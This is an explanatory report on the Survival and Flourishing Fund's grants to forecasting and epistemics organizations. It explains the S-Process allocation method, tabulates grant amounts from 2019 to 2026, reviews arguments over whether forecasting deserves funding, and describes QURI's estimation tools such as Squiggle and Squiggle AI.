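# Survival and Flourishing Fund grants to forecasting and epistemics organizations

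## How the fund chooses grants, and what it paid forecasting and epistemics groups

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) helps wealthy donors decide which groups working on humanity's long-term survival to support. Most of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, and most of it goes to work on the risks of artificial intelligence. A smaller part has gone to groups that forecast events, run websites where others forecast them, or build software for estimating uncertain quantities. People in the field often call this work "epistemics" because it concerns how people form accurate beliefs. From 2019 through 2025, SFF recommended about $9.1 million for ten such groups, about 6% of the money it organized in those years.

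The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a "virtual fund". It holds little money itself, but collects applications, recruits people to evaluate them and passes the results to donors, whom it calls Funders. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on threats to human survival and had itself received money from Tallinn. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher who co-founded that charity, set up SFF with Tallinn's support and helped develop its method of choosing grants. A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, builds the software SFF uses.

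### The S-Process

SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". It turns several evaluators' estimates of the value of extra money into recommended grant amounts. A round takes six to eight months.

An applicant first fills in a form that also requests a Speculation Grant, early money that SFF can pay before the round ends. People picked by Tallinn or an SFF adviser approve or refuse these requests, and approval guarantees the application a place in the round. SFF reports in its plan for 2026 that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant, so this early step largely determines which applications are evaluated. SFF normally deducts the early money from the final amount. If the early grant is larger than the final recommendation, the group keeps the early grant and gets nothing more.

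Evaluators called Recommenders then assess the applications. Rounds up to 2023 usually had six Recommenders, and the 2024 and 2025 rounds had twelve. Their membership changes between rounds, and some stay anonymous. For each application, a Recommender specifies a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do. The curve would fall steeply if, for example, the first $50,000 kept a two-person group running and the next $50,000 paid for a conference.

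The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) gives the clearest account of the next steps. An algorithm takes the Recommenders in turn and allocates money for each according to that person's curves. The Recommenders look at the resulting table, vote on which applications to discuss, debate them and revise their curves, and the software computes a new table. They repeat this until the last meeting. Meanwhile, the Funder specifies similar curves for the Recommenders, showing how valuable it would be to let each of them direct another dollar, so a Recommender whom Tallinn trusts more directs more of the money. At the end, the Funder can adjust the amounts by hand, and he can also make grants that the process did not endorse.

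Taking turns gives a different result from averaging. In an invented example, one Recommender values the next dollar to a forecasting group at 10 and to a biosecurity laboratory at 6, while a second Recommender values them at 0 and 6. The averages are 5 and 6, so a committee using averages would fund the laboratory first. Under the S-Process, the first Recommender's turns go to the forecasting group until its value on that person's curve drops to 6. The second Recommender's indifference doesn't block the grant. SFF intends this result and says the system generally favors applications that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over those that every Recommender wants.

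Since 2024 the fund has published enough detail to show the effect in actual grants. It now divides the Recommenders into three parallel tracks. The Main Track has six Recommenders, and the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track have three each. The Freedom Track looks for ways to keep AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track looks for uses of AI that help people with little power. All three tracks can fund any application whose place in the round is guaranteed. The fund also added a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator that allocates a share of the money using the average of the Recommenders' curves.

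The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a recommendation of $62,000 for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small non-profit that writes software for estimates with uncertainty. All of it came from the Main Track, with nothing from the other two tracks or the Synthetic Mean Recommender. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $750,000 for Metaculus, a platform on which thousands of people post probabilities for future events. Most of the money again came from the Main Track, which contributed $665,000. The Freedom Track contributed the other $85,000, and the Fairness Track and the synthetic average contributed nothing.

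Those last zeros are the closest available test, though a rough one, of what a committee that averaged the same opinions would have done. The Synthetic Mean Recommender controlled only $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended in 2024 and $3.58 million of the $34.33 million in 2025, and with a larger budget it might have funded QURI or Metaculus. SFF also doesn't break the amounts down by individual Recommender, so QURI's $62,000 could reflect strong support from one of six Recommenders or mild support from several.

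Support can also move between tracks from one year to the next. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development, got $352,000 of its $505,000 from the Freedom Track in 2024. In 2025, it got $1,530,000 of its $2,035,000 from the Main Track. Sage Future, which makes forecasting tools and demonstrations of AI, got all of its $170,000 in 2025 from the Freedom Track. A group's result thus depends a good deal on who evaluates it that year, and SFF warns past grantees that new Recommenders may see them differently.

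In the rounds from 2019 to early 2021 whose rules SFF has described, any Recommender could veto the Recommenders' official endorsement of a grant as a group, though the Funder could still fund it. SFF had dropped the veto by the second half of 2021. Since 2022, a Recommender who dislikes a grant can publicly disendorse it, and SFF marks the grant's entry with an asterisk. No forecasting or epistemics grant from 2022 through 2025 has an asterisk.

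In 2025, SFF also introduced Matching Pledges, in which the Funder promises to give a grantee between $0.25 and $4 for each dollar it raises from outside donors. The grantee chooses the rate. The algorithm boosted applicants who agreed to take some of their funding this way, because it counted the outside money as part of the grant's effect. The AI Futures Project was the only forecasting group with such a pledge that year. The pledge covered $500,000 of its $2,035,000, at one dollar for each dollar raised by June 30, 2026.

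### The grants to forecasting and epistemics groups

Forecasting has an advantage over most research a donor might fund because anyone can check the results later. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores 0.04.

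SFF has no official category for forecasting and epistemics, so any total depends on which groups are counted. This report includes a group if its main product is forecasts, estimates, or tools for making them. That covers prediction markets, whose prices can be read as probabilities of future events, and epistemic tools (software or services that help people form more accurate beliefs) if estimation is central to them. Two of the ten groups fit loosely: Ought, which built AI tools for research and reasoning in general, and The Unjournal, which pays experts to publicly evaluate and rate research.

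The table covers only S-Process rounds. "H1" and "H2" are SFF's labels for the first and second halves of a year. The last column shows the 2026 Main Round results.

| Grantee | Main product | Recommended amounts by round | Total through 2025 | 2026 Main Round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Forecasts and scenarios of AI development | 2024: $505,000; 2025: $2,035,000 (including a $500,000 Matching Pledge) | $2,540,000 | $1,305,000 |
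| Manifold Markets | Prediction market | 2022-H1: $343,000; 2023-H1: $1,241,000 | $1,584,000 | none |
| AI Impacts | Research and expert surveys on the future of AI | 2019-Q4: $100,000; 2021-H1: $303,000; 2022-H2: $546,000; 2023-H2: $341,000 | $1,290,000 | $351,000 |
| Ought | AI tools for research and reasoning | 2019-Q4: $250,000; 2021-H2: $542,000; 2023-H1: $358,000 | $1,150,000 | none |
| Metaculus | Forecasting platform | 2025: $750,000 | $750,000 | none |
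| QURI | Software for estimates with uncertainty | 2020-H1: $60,000; 2022-H1: $461,000; 2024: $62,000 | $583,000 | none |
| The Unjournal | Public evaluation and rating of research | 2023-H1: $565,000 | $565,000 | none |
| Social Science Prediction Platform | Forecasts of research results | 2022-H1: $346,000 | $346,000 | none |
| Sage Future | Forecasting tools and AI demonstrations | 2025: $170,000 | $170,000 | $298,000 |
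| Sentinel | Forecasts and warnings of global catastrophes | 2024: $131,000 | $131,000 | none |
| All ten | | | $9,109,000 | $1,954,000 |

The $60,000 figure for QURI in early 2020 is less well sourced than the others because it comes from a secondary listing of SFF's grants rather than the fund's own announcement. Without it, the total would be $9.05 million.

All these amounts are recommendations. Each SFF announcement cautions that a grant might fall through if the Funder finds it too difficult or slow to arrange, and that other grants might be added later. The AI Futures Project's pledge was also conditional. The amounts are therefore a good guide to what the process favored, but a slightly less reliable guide to what organizations received.

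The grants listed in SFF's round announcements were for general support, which grantees may spend as they see fit. Groups that lacked charitable status or had a parent organization received the money through another charity. AI Impacts, for instance, received its grants through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety organization. The announcements give each grant's recipient, amount and purpose, but not the reasons for it. Those are available only from applicants or from Recommenders who chose to publish their own.

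Tallinn supplied nearly all the money through 2025, directly or through SFF's founding grant. In the first round, for example, *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists $250,000 for Ought, with $150,000 from Tallinn and $100,000 from the fund's own account. The two exceptions were both for AI Impacts. *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $82,000 from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. In the second round of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed $162,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology.

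### How large a share

The round totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, plus the 2025 figure, add up to about $146 million since 2019. The ten groups' $9.1 million is 6% of that. SFF's Initiative Committee also makes grants without waiting for applications. Including its 2024 grants raises the total to just over $150 million, and the ten groups' share is still 6%.

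The share varied widely around the average. In the first round, AI Impacts and Ought together received 17% of $2 million. In the second round of 2020, none of the ten groups received anything (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2020). The share peaked for the middle years in the first half of 2022, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) recommended $1.15 million for QURI, Manifold Markets and the Social Science Prediction Platform, about 14% of the round. A year later the share was 10% of a much larger round, mostly because of Manifold's $1,241,000. By 2024 it had fallen below 4%.

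Forecasting's share of the 2025 round depends on whether the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI, counts as a forecasting group or an AI group. Together with Metaculus and Sage Future, it received 8.6% of the money recommended. Without it, the figure is 2.7%. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outside analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, seems to count it as an AI group. The analysis assigns about 86% of the round to AI and 7% to biosecurity, and puts forecasting in the remainder with causes such as fertility and longevity. That remainder is about $2.4 million, too little to include the AI Futures Project's $2 million as well as the grants to Metaculus and the others. Both ways of counting are defensible, but a claim that SFF has become much keener on forecasting since 2024 rests on the AI Futures Project alone.

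Other borderline cases matter less. The Initiative Committee gave $400,000 in 2024 to Rootclaim, a company that calculates probabilities for disputed questions. Rootclaim would meet the rule, but its grant did not go through the S-Process. The committee gave another $600,000 to Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI progress and estimates of where it is heading. Epoch AI is a closer call, but it is not in the table because its main product is measurement. Adding both grants would bring the total through 2025 to $10.1 million.

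The largest omissions are Lightcone Infrastructure and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Lightcone runs LessWrong, an online forum for discussing reasoning and AI, and CFAR is known for workshops that teach reasoning skills. A broad definition of epistemics would include both, but neither mainly produces forecasts or estimation tools. Together they received almost as much as the ten groups combined, so including them would change what the total measures.

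Lightcone and LessWrong had about $6.9 million in recommendations from 2021 through 2025. This includes $880,000 listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), of which $500,000 came from another donor, the Casey and Family Foundation. CFAR had at least $2.1 million, more than half of it in a single grant of $1,207,000 in early 2021. Its last sizable grant was $450,000, listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022). CFAR also appears in several rounds as the charity receiving money for Lightcone, so those grants are easy to count twice. Including Lightcone and LessWrong and CFAR would double the total through 2025 to about $18.1 million and raise the share to 12%.

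### The 2026 round

The 2026 Main Round was by far SFF's largest. The fund expects to distribute $63.64 million, compared with an estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major donor to AI safety work, joined Tallinn as a second Funder.

The forecasting groups gained little from the growth. Three of the ten received recommendations, for a total of $1.95 million, or 3% of the round. Two thirds of that went to the AI Futures Project, all from Tallinn, and without it the forecasting groups' share is 1%. Moskovitz provided most of the money for the other two: $239,000 of AI Impacts' $351,000 and all but $7,000 of Sage Future's $298,000. Epoch AI received $646,000, and Lightcone received $3.68 million, nearly twice as much as the three forecasting groups combined.

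QURI, Metaculus and Manifold Markets are not on the 2026 list. SFF publishes only the applications it recommends, so their absence could mean that the Recommenders passed them over or that they never applied.

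## Why these groups were funded, and the objections

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives no reasons for these grants in its grant list or round announcements. The groups made their case in their applications, but the Fund shares applications and evaluations with people other than its evaluators, affiliates and donors only if the applicant permits it. The publicly available reasons come from Tallinn's guidance to evaluators, one Recommender's memoir of a round, another fund that backed Manifold, and people who run forecasting projects.

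### Tallinn's priorities

Tallinn gives SFF a statement of his philanthropic priorities, which SFF passes on to applicants and evaluators. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020) pointed readers to a page explaining his policies as a donor. By the second half of 2022, SFF was telling applicants which areas its largest funder was "more interested in funding" (*SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement*, 2022), and it included his guidance again in 2024 and 2026.

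Tallinn's priorities guide the evaluators, but according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), evaluators are free to support work outside his priority areas and sometimes do. The people who approve Speculation Grants also weigh his priorities against SFF's mission and their own judgment. A grant to a forecasting group is therefore weak evidence that Tallinn wanted to fund forecasting as such.

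The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has also stated aims of its own, but forecasting is not among them. *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) sets out the aims of the Freedom and Fairness Tracks, and the closest to epistemics is the Freedom Track's interest in free speech as a means of "exploring and improving our future". SFF's special rounds added in 2026 cover climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Forecasting groups have had to compete with all other applicants, mostly AI safety organizations.

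### A Recommender's account of the 2021 round

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was one of six Recommenders for the round in the second half of 2021, which distributed $9.6 million. He later published a long account of the round. He considered AI risk by far the most important cause and was confident that Tallinn did too.

Ought was the only one of the ten forecasting and epistemics groups to receive money in that round, and at first Mowshowitz thought its work was harmful. Ought was using GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, to help researchers with tasks such as suggesting questions and classifying data. He expected this to speed up the routine parts of research but not the hard thinking, so it would mainly benefit people who produce papers for show.

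Mowshowitz became less opposed to the Ought grant after Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, explained the project to him differently. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, had proposed that people could break a large problem into many small ones, each solvable by one person in a limited time, such as an hour. Ought was testing whether this was practical and whether AI could help with the pieces. If people could make sure that an AI system handled each piece as intended, they might be able to trust its answer to the whole problem. Mowshowitz still had doubts, but he decided that the likely benefits outweighed the harms. He stopped arguing against the grant and left it to others to fund.

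He also noticed that much of the other Recommenders' enthusiasm seemed to come from knowing the people at Ought and trusting them to avoid doing harm. By his account, then, the case for Ought was about AI safety and the quality of the team, and had little to do with forecasting accuracy.

Mowshowitz looked for prediction markets to fund and asked Robin Hanson, an economist who has promoted such markets for decades, whether any projects were ready. Hanson's idea for spending a million dollars was "fire-the-CEO" markets, which would estimate how a company's value would change if its chief executive left, but nobody was available to run them.

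The account also suggests that the bar for funding was low that year. Mowshowitz believed that any Recommender given the whole budget would have returned a substantial part of it for lack of good uses. An applicant mostly had to persuade one person that its work was better than nothing. Usually only one Recommender investigated an applicant, for a few hours at most, and many applicants were not investigated at all. Ought's grant that year is therefore poor evidence that anyone ranked it above the leading AI safety groups.

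Competition for SFF grants was much stiffer by 2025. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) described SFF's money as "getting ridiculously contested". Metaculus and the AI Futures Project probably faced more competition that year than Ought had in 2021.

### Another fund's reasons for backing Manifold

The Long-Term Future Fund, which is separate from SFF, explains some of its grants in detail. It draws on donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In February 2022 it gave Manifold's three founders $200,000 to work on their prediction market for four months. SFF recommended its first grant to Manifold in a round held in the first half of 2022.

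*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a report on 327 of the fund's grants, includes notes by Linchuan Zhang, who evaluated Manifold's application. Zhang recommended it for two main reasons: the grant would bring three engineers, roughly of the standard Google hires, into work on the long-term future, and it would support a close-knit software team, which Zhang thought the movement lacked. Zhang had also heard good things about Manifold from early users, and had the impression that the team was developing its software far faster than Metaculus and other forecasting projects. Zhang wrote that these reasons were enough to justify the grant and that it was not, at the time, a bet on play-money prediction markets.

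In June 2023, Zhang added that the grant's value had become harder to judge. Manifold was doing at least as well as expected, but investors had become less generous to startups and the movement had lost much of its funding, so $200,000 was a bigger sacrifice than it had seemed. Zhang was still broadly glad that Manifold existed and thought it helped people practice forming accurate beliefs.

This shows that a funder can back a forecasting platform without being convinced that its forecasts will improve anyone's decisions, but it doesn't show why SFF's Recommenders chose Manifold. Zhang's case for Manifold, like the support for Ought that Mowshowitz described, relied heavily on the people involved.

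### From better estimates to better decisions

Supporters of forecasting also argue more generally that decisions about AI depend on quantities nobody knows, such as when AI systems will be able to do most jobs or how much a safeguard would reduce the risk of a biological attack. In their view, better methods and tools produce more accurate estimates of those quantities, and companies, governments and donors use the estimates to make better decisions.

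The grants do good only if every step holds. Suppose a foundation will pay for a $10 million safeguard if it thinks a threat has at least a 10% chance of occurring, and its current estimate is 15%. If forecasters correct the estimate to 12%, the foundation will still buy the safeguard, however good their work is. A correction to 5% would let it spend the $10 million elsewhere, but only if someone at the foundation reads the forecast and believes it.

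Some objections concern whether the estimates are more accurate. Forecasters earn trust through their record on settled questions, but the most important questions about AI may be settled late or never. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods and runs expert surveys, faced this problem when it compared people worried about AI with skeptics. It defined one form of existential catastrophe as a collapse lasting at least a million years. It also asked for the probability that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, and the median answer was 32% among the worried participants and 1% among the skeptics. It may take decades before Brier scores can show which group forecast better.

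The institute partly addresses this by looking for questions that resolve earlier, on which the two sides disagree and whose outcomes would change their minds. Such questions are hard to find. In the LessWrong discussion of *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, the organizer of a yearly survey of AI forecasts reported that people who expected highly advanced AI before 2030 and those who expected it later had scored about equally well. This is weak evidence because the survey had few questions, but the result gave policymakers little help in deciding whom to believe. The organizer was unsure how much good the survey had done and ran it again partly because it took little time.

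A version of the same post set off a long argument about funding on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, by a forecaster who was once ranked first on Manifold, estimates that donors in the movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. For that money, the author argues, someone should be able to point to important decisions that forecasts demonstrably improved, just as charities can point to hens living outside cages or about 200,000 lives saved by preventing malaria. The author thinks forecasting's supporters started with a tool they liked and then looked for a problem to solve with it, and that forecasting survives because it is enjoyable and has become part of the movement's culture.

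The author names Metaculus, Manifold, Sage and QURI's programming language, Squiggle, among the projects that received money. SFF recommended about $3.1 million for those four groups through 2025, which is small compared with the $100 million estimate. The author also complains that donors pay for platforms and tools instead of paying forecasters to answer important questions. This criticism applies to only part of SFF's record, since about $4.0 million of its $9.1 million went to the AI Futures Project, AI Impacts and Sentinel, which mostly produce forecasts or surveys themselves.

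Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied at length. His best public example concerns benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do. In one of the institute's tournaments, forecasters predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, later invited proposals for better benchmarks. Rosenberg said he had been told that the tournament played a part in this decision, and the foundation cites the tournament in its public explanation. This is reasonable evidence that forecasts influenced a funder, but it doesn't show whether the new benchmarks made AI any safer.

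His other examples are harder to assess. Rosenberg said that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, and had advised senior US national security officials. He said most of the details were confidential. The institute shares them with its funders, who may therefore have better evidence than the public does, but they are also judging work they have already paid for. The post's author was unconvinced and pointed out that Rosenberg's job depends on forecasting being useful. He or she wanted to know how much the improved decisions were worth and how much more likely the institute had made them.

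Eva Vivalt, an economist involved in the Social Science Prediction Platform, an SFF grantee, suggested a way to estimate this. Her comment is the closest thing in the dispute to a grantee making its own case. She said that organizations and governments that together spend more than $100 billion a year were interested in forecasts, although she expected the vast majority to do nothing substantial with them. She proposed finding out what share of an organization's spending is informed by forecasts, and then how much the forecasts improve that spending. To use invented figures, if forecasts informed 1% of a $1 billion annual budget and made that part 2% more effective, the gain would be worth $200,000 a year. The result depends heavily on both percentages, and Vivalt knew of no randomized trials that had measured the effect, though she was working on one.

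A commenter on *new open philanthropy grantmaking program forecasting*, the announcement of Open Philanthropy's forecasting program, wanted forecasting groups to try to make money, because revenue would suggest that they provide something of value. But revenue from prediction markets can show that people enjoy betting without showing that anyone makes better decisions about AI. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest, handle tens of billions of dollars in trades a month, but the post's author complains that much of this is betting on basketball players and on the price of bitcoin over the next five minutes.

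**Alternative uses of the money.** Even useful forecasts may be worth less than the safety research that the same money could buy. One reader of Rosenberg's reply said that little of it remained without the arguments about AI, and concluded that forecasting should have to compete with the rest of AI safety. Rosenberg largely agreed. He proposed treating "AI measurement" as a separate field, alongside technical safety research and governance, and using it to provide them with evidence about risks and about which policies work.

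SFF's Recommenders already compare giving the next dollar to Metaculus with giving it to a safety laboratory, so the objection has less force against SFF than against a donor with a separate forecasting budget. But an organization can get a grant through the S-Process with only one enthusiastic Recommender, so a grant doesn't mean that the Recommenders as a group preferred forecasting to safety research.

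### Recommenders' ties to grantees

Some Recommenders lead organizations that apply to SFF. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, served in the second half of 2021, when Lightcone received a grant. Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, served on the Main Track in 2025, when the institute was recommended for $1,607,000. No publicly named Recommender in 2025 led any of the three forecasting groups funded that year.

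Mowshowitz described the rules on such conflicts in 2021. Recommenders read through the list of applicants and declared any conflicts of interest, and the group voted on each one. A Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not otherwise discuss it or give it money. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from Lightcone's application, and he believed Lightcone lost a fair amount of money he would otherwise have directed to it.

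The 2025 results are consistent with such a rule. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures show that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received only $46,000 from the Main Track, where Bourgon and Soares served, and the remaining $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field if a fund wants evaluators who know the work, and they are not evidence of misconduct.

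The rules can still give an advantage to applicants whom Recommenders already know. SFF requires Recommenders only to skim each application and lets them invite groups to apply. Mowshowitz wrote that when time was short, Recommenders relied on existing impressions and on the word of people they trusted, which helped applicants they already knew. Outsiders can't measure how much this matters for forecasting groups, because SFF keeps Recommenders' names private unless they agree to be identified. Three of the six in Mowshowitz's round and three of the twelve in 2025 chose to remain anonymous.

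## What the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute built

Ozzie Gooen founded QURI in 2019 to make estimation software, mainly for researchers in and around effective altruism. It never had more than a few full-time staff and now has none. In June 2026, QURI announced that it was moving into "maintenance mode", keeping its main software running but ending new development and research. Gooen left for an AI safety job at Google DeepMind.

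According to its own timeline, QURI began as a home for Gooen's projects and those of Parallel Forecast, a venture by Ben Goldhaber and Jacob Lagerros that later went inactive. In 2020, QURI obtained charitable status and its first SFF grant, and Gooen left the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford, to run QURI full-time. Nuño Sempere worked at QURI as a researcher for a few years, and Slava Matyukhin then joined as a software engineer. In its last year, QURI consisted mainly of Gooen.

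QURI's board has included Andrew Critch, who set up SFF. SFF's announcements don't show who handled QURI's applications, so outsiders can't tell whether Critch was involved.

SFF doesn't publish applications, so the closest thing to a record of what QURI promised funders is its description of itself in tax filings. Cause IQ's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Inst*, a page summarizing those filings, gives QURI's aim as advancing forecasting and epistemics "to improve the long-term future of humanity". QURI planned to do this by finding systematic ways to estimate the quantities that matter most to important decisions, a plan broad enough to cover nearly everything it later did.

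### Squiggle

QURI's main product is Squiggle, a free programming language for making estimates, which it opened to the public in August 2022. The user writes a range where a spreadsheet would have a single number. Squiggle treats the range as a probability distribution, which specifies how likely each value is, and arithmetic on distributions produces another distribution.

Suppose a new organization expects to employ two to five people, at a cost of $80,000 to $150,000 each. Its yearly staff bill takes three lines:

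```
staff = 2 to 5
costPerPerson = 80k to 150k
total = staff * costPerPerson
```

*Squiggle Functions Reference* defines "to" as a lognormal distribution with a 90% confidence interval between the two numbers. The first line means a 5% chance of fewer than two staff and a 5% chance of more than five. A lognormal distribution never goes below zero and has a longer tail on the high side. Its median is the square root of the product of the two end points, which is about 3.2 people and $109,500 per person here.

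One way to calculate the total is to draw a number of staff and a cost at random, multiply them, and repeat this thousands of times. Half the results would be below about $346,000, and 90% would be between about $199,000 and $604,000.

Multiplying the end points gives a much wider range, $160,000 to $750,000. That range is too wide because both inputs are rarely extreme in the same direction. The chance that staff and cost both fall below their ranges is 5% of 5%, or 1 in 400. The total falls between $160,000 and $750,000 about 98% of the time.

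The exact figures come from taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The tops of the staff and cost ranges are 1.58 and 1.37 times their respective medians, and the natural logarithms of those ratios are 0.458 and 0.314. Independent spreads combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.556 here and corresponds to a ratio of 1.743. Dividing and multiplying the median total by that ratio gives $199,000 and $604,000, respectively.

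This calculation assumes that the two inputs are independent. An organization that raises a lot of money might hire more people and also pay them more, which would widen the range. One with a fixed budget might have to choose between two highly paid people and five lower-paid ones, which would narrow it. The table shows how much correlation between the logarithms of the inputs changes the range.

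| Assumption | 90% range for the total |
|---|---|
| Independent inputs | $199,000 to $604,000 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | $177,000 to $679,000 |
| Staff and cost rise together perfectly | $160,000 to $750,000 |
| One rises exactly as the other falls | $300,000 to $400,000 |
| Independent inputs, but each range has only a 50% chance of being right | $89,000 to $1,343,000 |

The last row shows the most serious problem. If the user is overconfident and the "90%" ranges contain the true value only half the time, the correct range for the total is far wider than the one Squiggle displays. Squiggle can keep someone from multiplying uncertainties wrongly, but its arithmetic can't reveal that the ranges they entered are too narrow.

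Programmers could already do such calculations in other languages. QURI argued for making its own because Squiggle models would be short and easy to read, would run in a web browser, and would let anyone check the reasoning without buying expensive risk-analysis software. But Squiggle was a small language with few ready-made libraries, and it couldn't do Bayesian inference, the standard way of updating an estimate from data.

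Some users wanted Squiggle's approach without its new language. One built Squigglepy, a Python package that reproduces many of Squiggle's functions. *Announcing Squigglepy* explains that the package lets people use those functions alongside Python's other statistical tools. Squigglepy is good evidence that Squiggle influenced how people build estimates, but it also gave them a reason not to use Squiggle itself.

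There is little evidence that Squiggle affected real decisions. When it came out, the Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had begun experimenting with it to estimate the value of grants. QURI did not name any grant that changed as a result, and the Future Fund soon closed. The Future Fund was also a QURI donor, so its interest is weak evidence of demand among people with no connection to QURI.

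The other prominent example involves GiveWell, which recommends charities based on cost-effectiveness estimates. In 2022, Sam Nolan published analyses that added uncertainty to some of GiveWell's models. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work written by language models, lists about 300 hours of work on GiveWell's estimates as evidence of Squiggle's adoption. The figure deserves little weight because the wiki's numbers are often guesses. The existence of these analyses also doesn't show that GiveWell moved any money because of them.

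QURI also tried to attract users with prizes. In 2022, it offered $1,000 for simple Squiggle models and $5,000 for estimates of the social value of careers recommended by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice.

### Guesstimate, Metaforecast and Squiggle Hub

Gooen's best-known tool, Guesstimate, is a spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges. He and a co-founder launched it in 2016, before QURI existed. It works by random sampling, using 5,000 samples for a distribution with fixed inputs, according to its *Distributions* page. Guesstimate suits people who don't program, but large models become hard to manage, which was one reason for creating Squiggle.

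Guesstimate began as a business. Several customers were fairly happy with it, but the founders saw few ways to earn much more from it and largely stopped developing it. Gooen later said that reaching a larger market would probably have required changing the product, and that he cared more about helping altruistic researchers than about selling to companies. QURI still maintains Guesstimate. Gooen wrote in June 2026 that researchers doing valuable work still used Guesstimate and Squiggle, but gave no names or figures.

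Metaforecast, launched in March 2021, let people search forecasts from many platforms in one place. An early commenter on *Introducing Metaforecast* thought that, in retrospect, somebody should obviously have built it already. In late 2022, QURI added charts and a way for other programs to retrieve the data. By June 2026, Metaforecast had not worked for some time, and QURI was formally closing it along with Foretold, an earlier QURI forecasting site.

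In August 2023, QURI launched Squiggle Hub, a website for writing and sharing Squiggle models. QURI described it in *Announcing Squiggle Hub* as "a more powerful, but less visual" Guesstimate and hoped it would eventually be much more valuable. At launch it held only a few small models by QURI and some friends, all of them public. QURI's newsletter, the QURI Medley, announced private models later that month and further releases of Squiggle up to January 2024. QURI is keeping the site running but has published no figures for its overall use.

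### Tools that use language models

By January 2025, QURI had concluded that Squiggle and Guesstimate were too hard for many of their intended users. Even highly skilled experts often struggled with the basic programming and made errors in their models. QURI's purpose was to make this kind of modeling accessible and reliable, so it built Squiggle AI, which lets people describe what they want to estimate in ordinary English.

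Squiggle AI sends the request to a language model, originally Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, along with about 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of material on Squiggle. The model drafts the program. If the code fails to run, Squiggle AI returns the errors to the model until the code works. The model can then check the results for suspicious values and improve the explanations, as many times as the user asks. A typical run took between 20 seconds and three minutes, cost QURI 10 to 35 cents, and produced 100 to 200 lines of code.

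Gooen, the main user of Squiggle AI, found that he could build a model with it in 10 to 30 minutes instead of two or three hours. The roughly 20 people who attended three workshops strongly preferred it to writing the code themselves. In the months before the announcement, 30 people outside the team ran it 168 times, an average of fewer than six times each. One was using it to research how to make zakat, the charitable giving required by Islam, more effective.

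Nobody had measured the quality of Squiggle AI's estimates. QURI said this was because cost-effectiveness estimates rarely have a known right answer to compare them with, and because formal tests were complex and expensive. It warned that the outputs were often highly overconfident, left out important considerations and could differ greatly between runs on the same question. In one example, Squiggle AI valued the social benefits of smoking for a teenager at $500 to $2,000 a year, which QURI called clearly overconfident. The tool made models much easier to build but did not solve the problem in the last row of the table.

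QURI next built a website, RoastMyPost, to check other people's reasoning. It runs separate automated checks on blog posts and research documents for factual errors, fallacies, arithmetic mistakes, broken links and doubtful forecasts (Gooen, 2025, *Announcing RoastMyPost*). The fact check searches the web for relevant information, and a language model then judges the claim.

Gooen warned that the checks raised many false alarms and recommended them only for flagging possible problems for a person to review. Aidan Kankyoku found that most of the flags on his post came from misunderstandings. The fallacy check flagged one sentence as unsupported although most of the post supported it, and the fact check wrongly stated that there were more farmed chickens than farmed shrimp. He saw almost nothing he thought needed changing. David Reinstein found the site useful for his own posts and for considering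 research at The Unjournal, another SFF grantee. This is one of the few cases of a named person using a QURI tool in an organization's work, though he gave no example of an evaluation that the tool changed.

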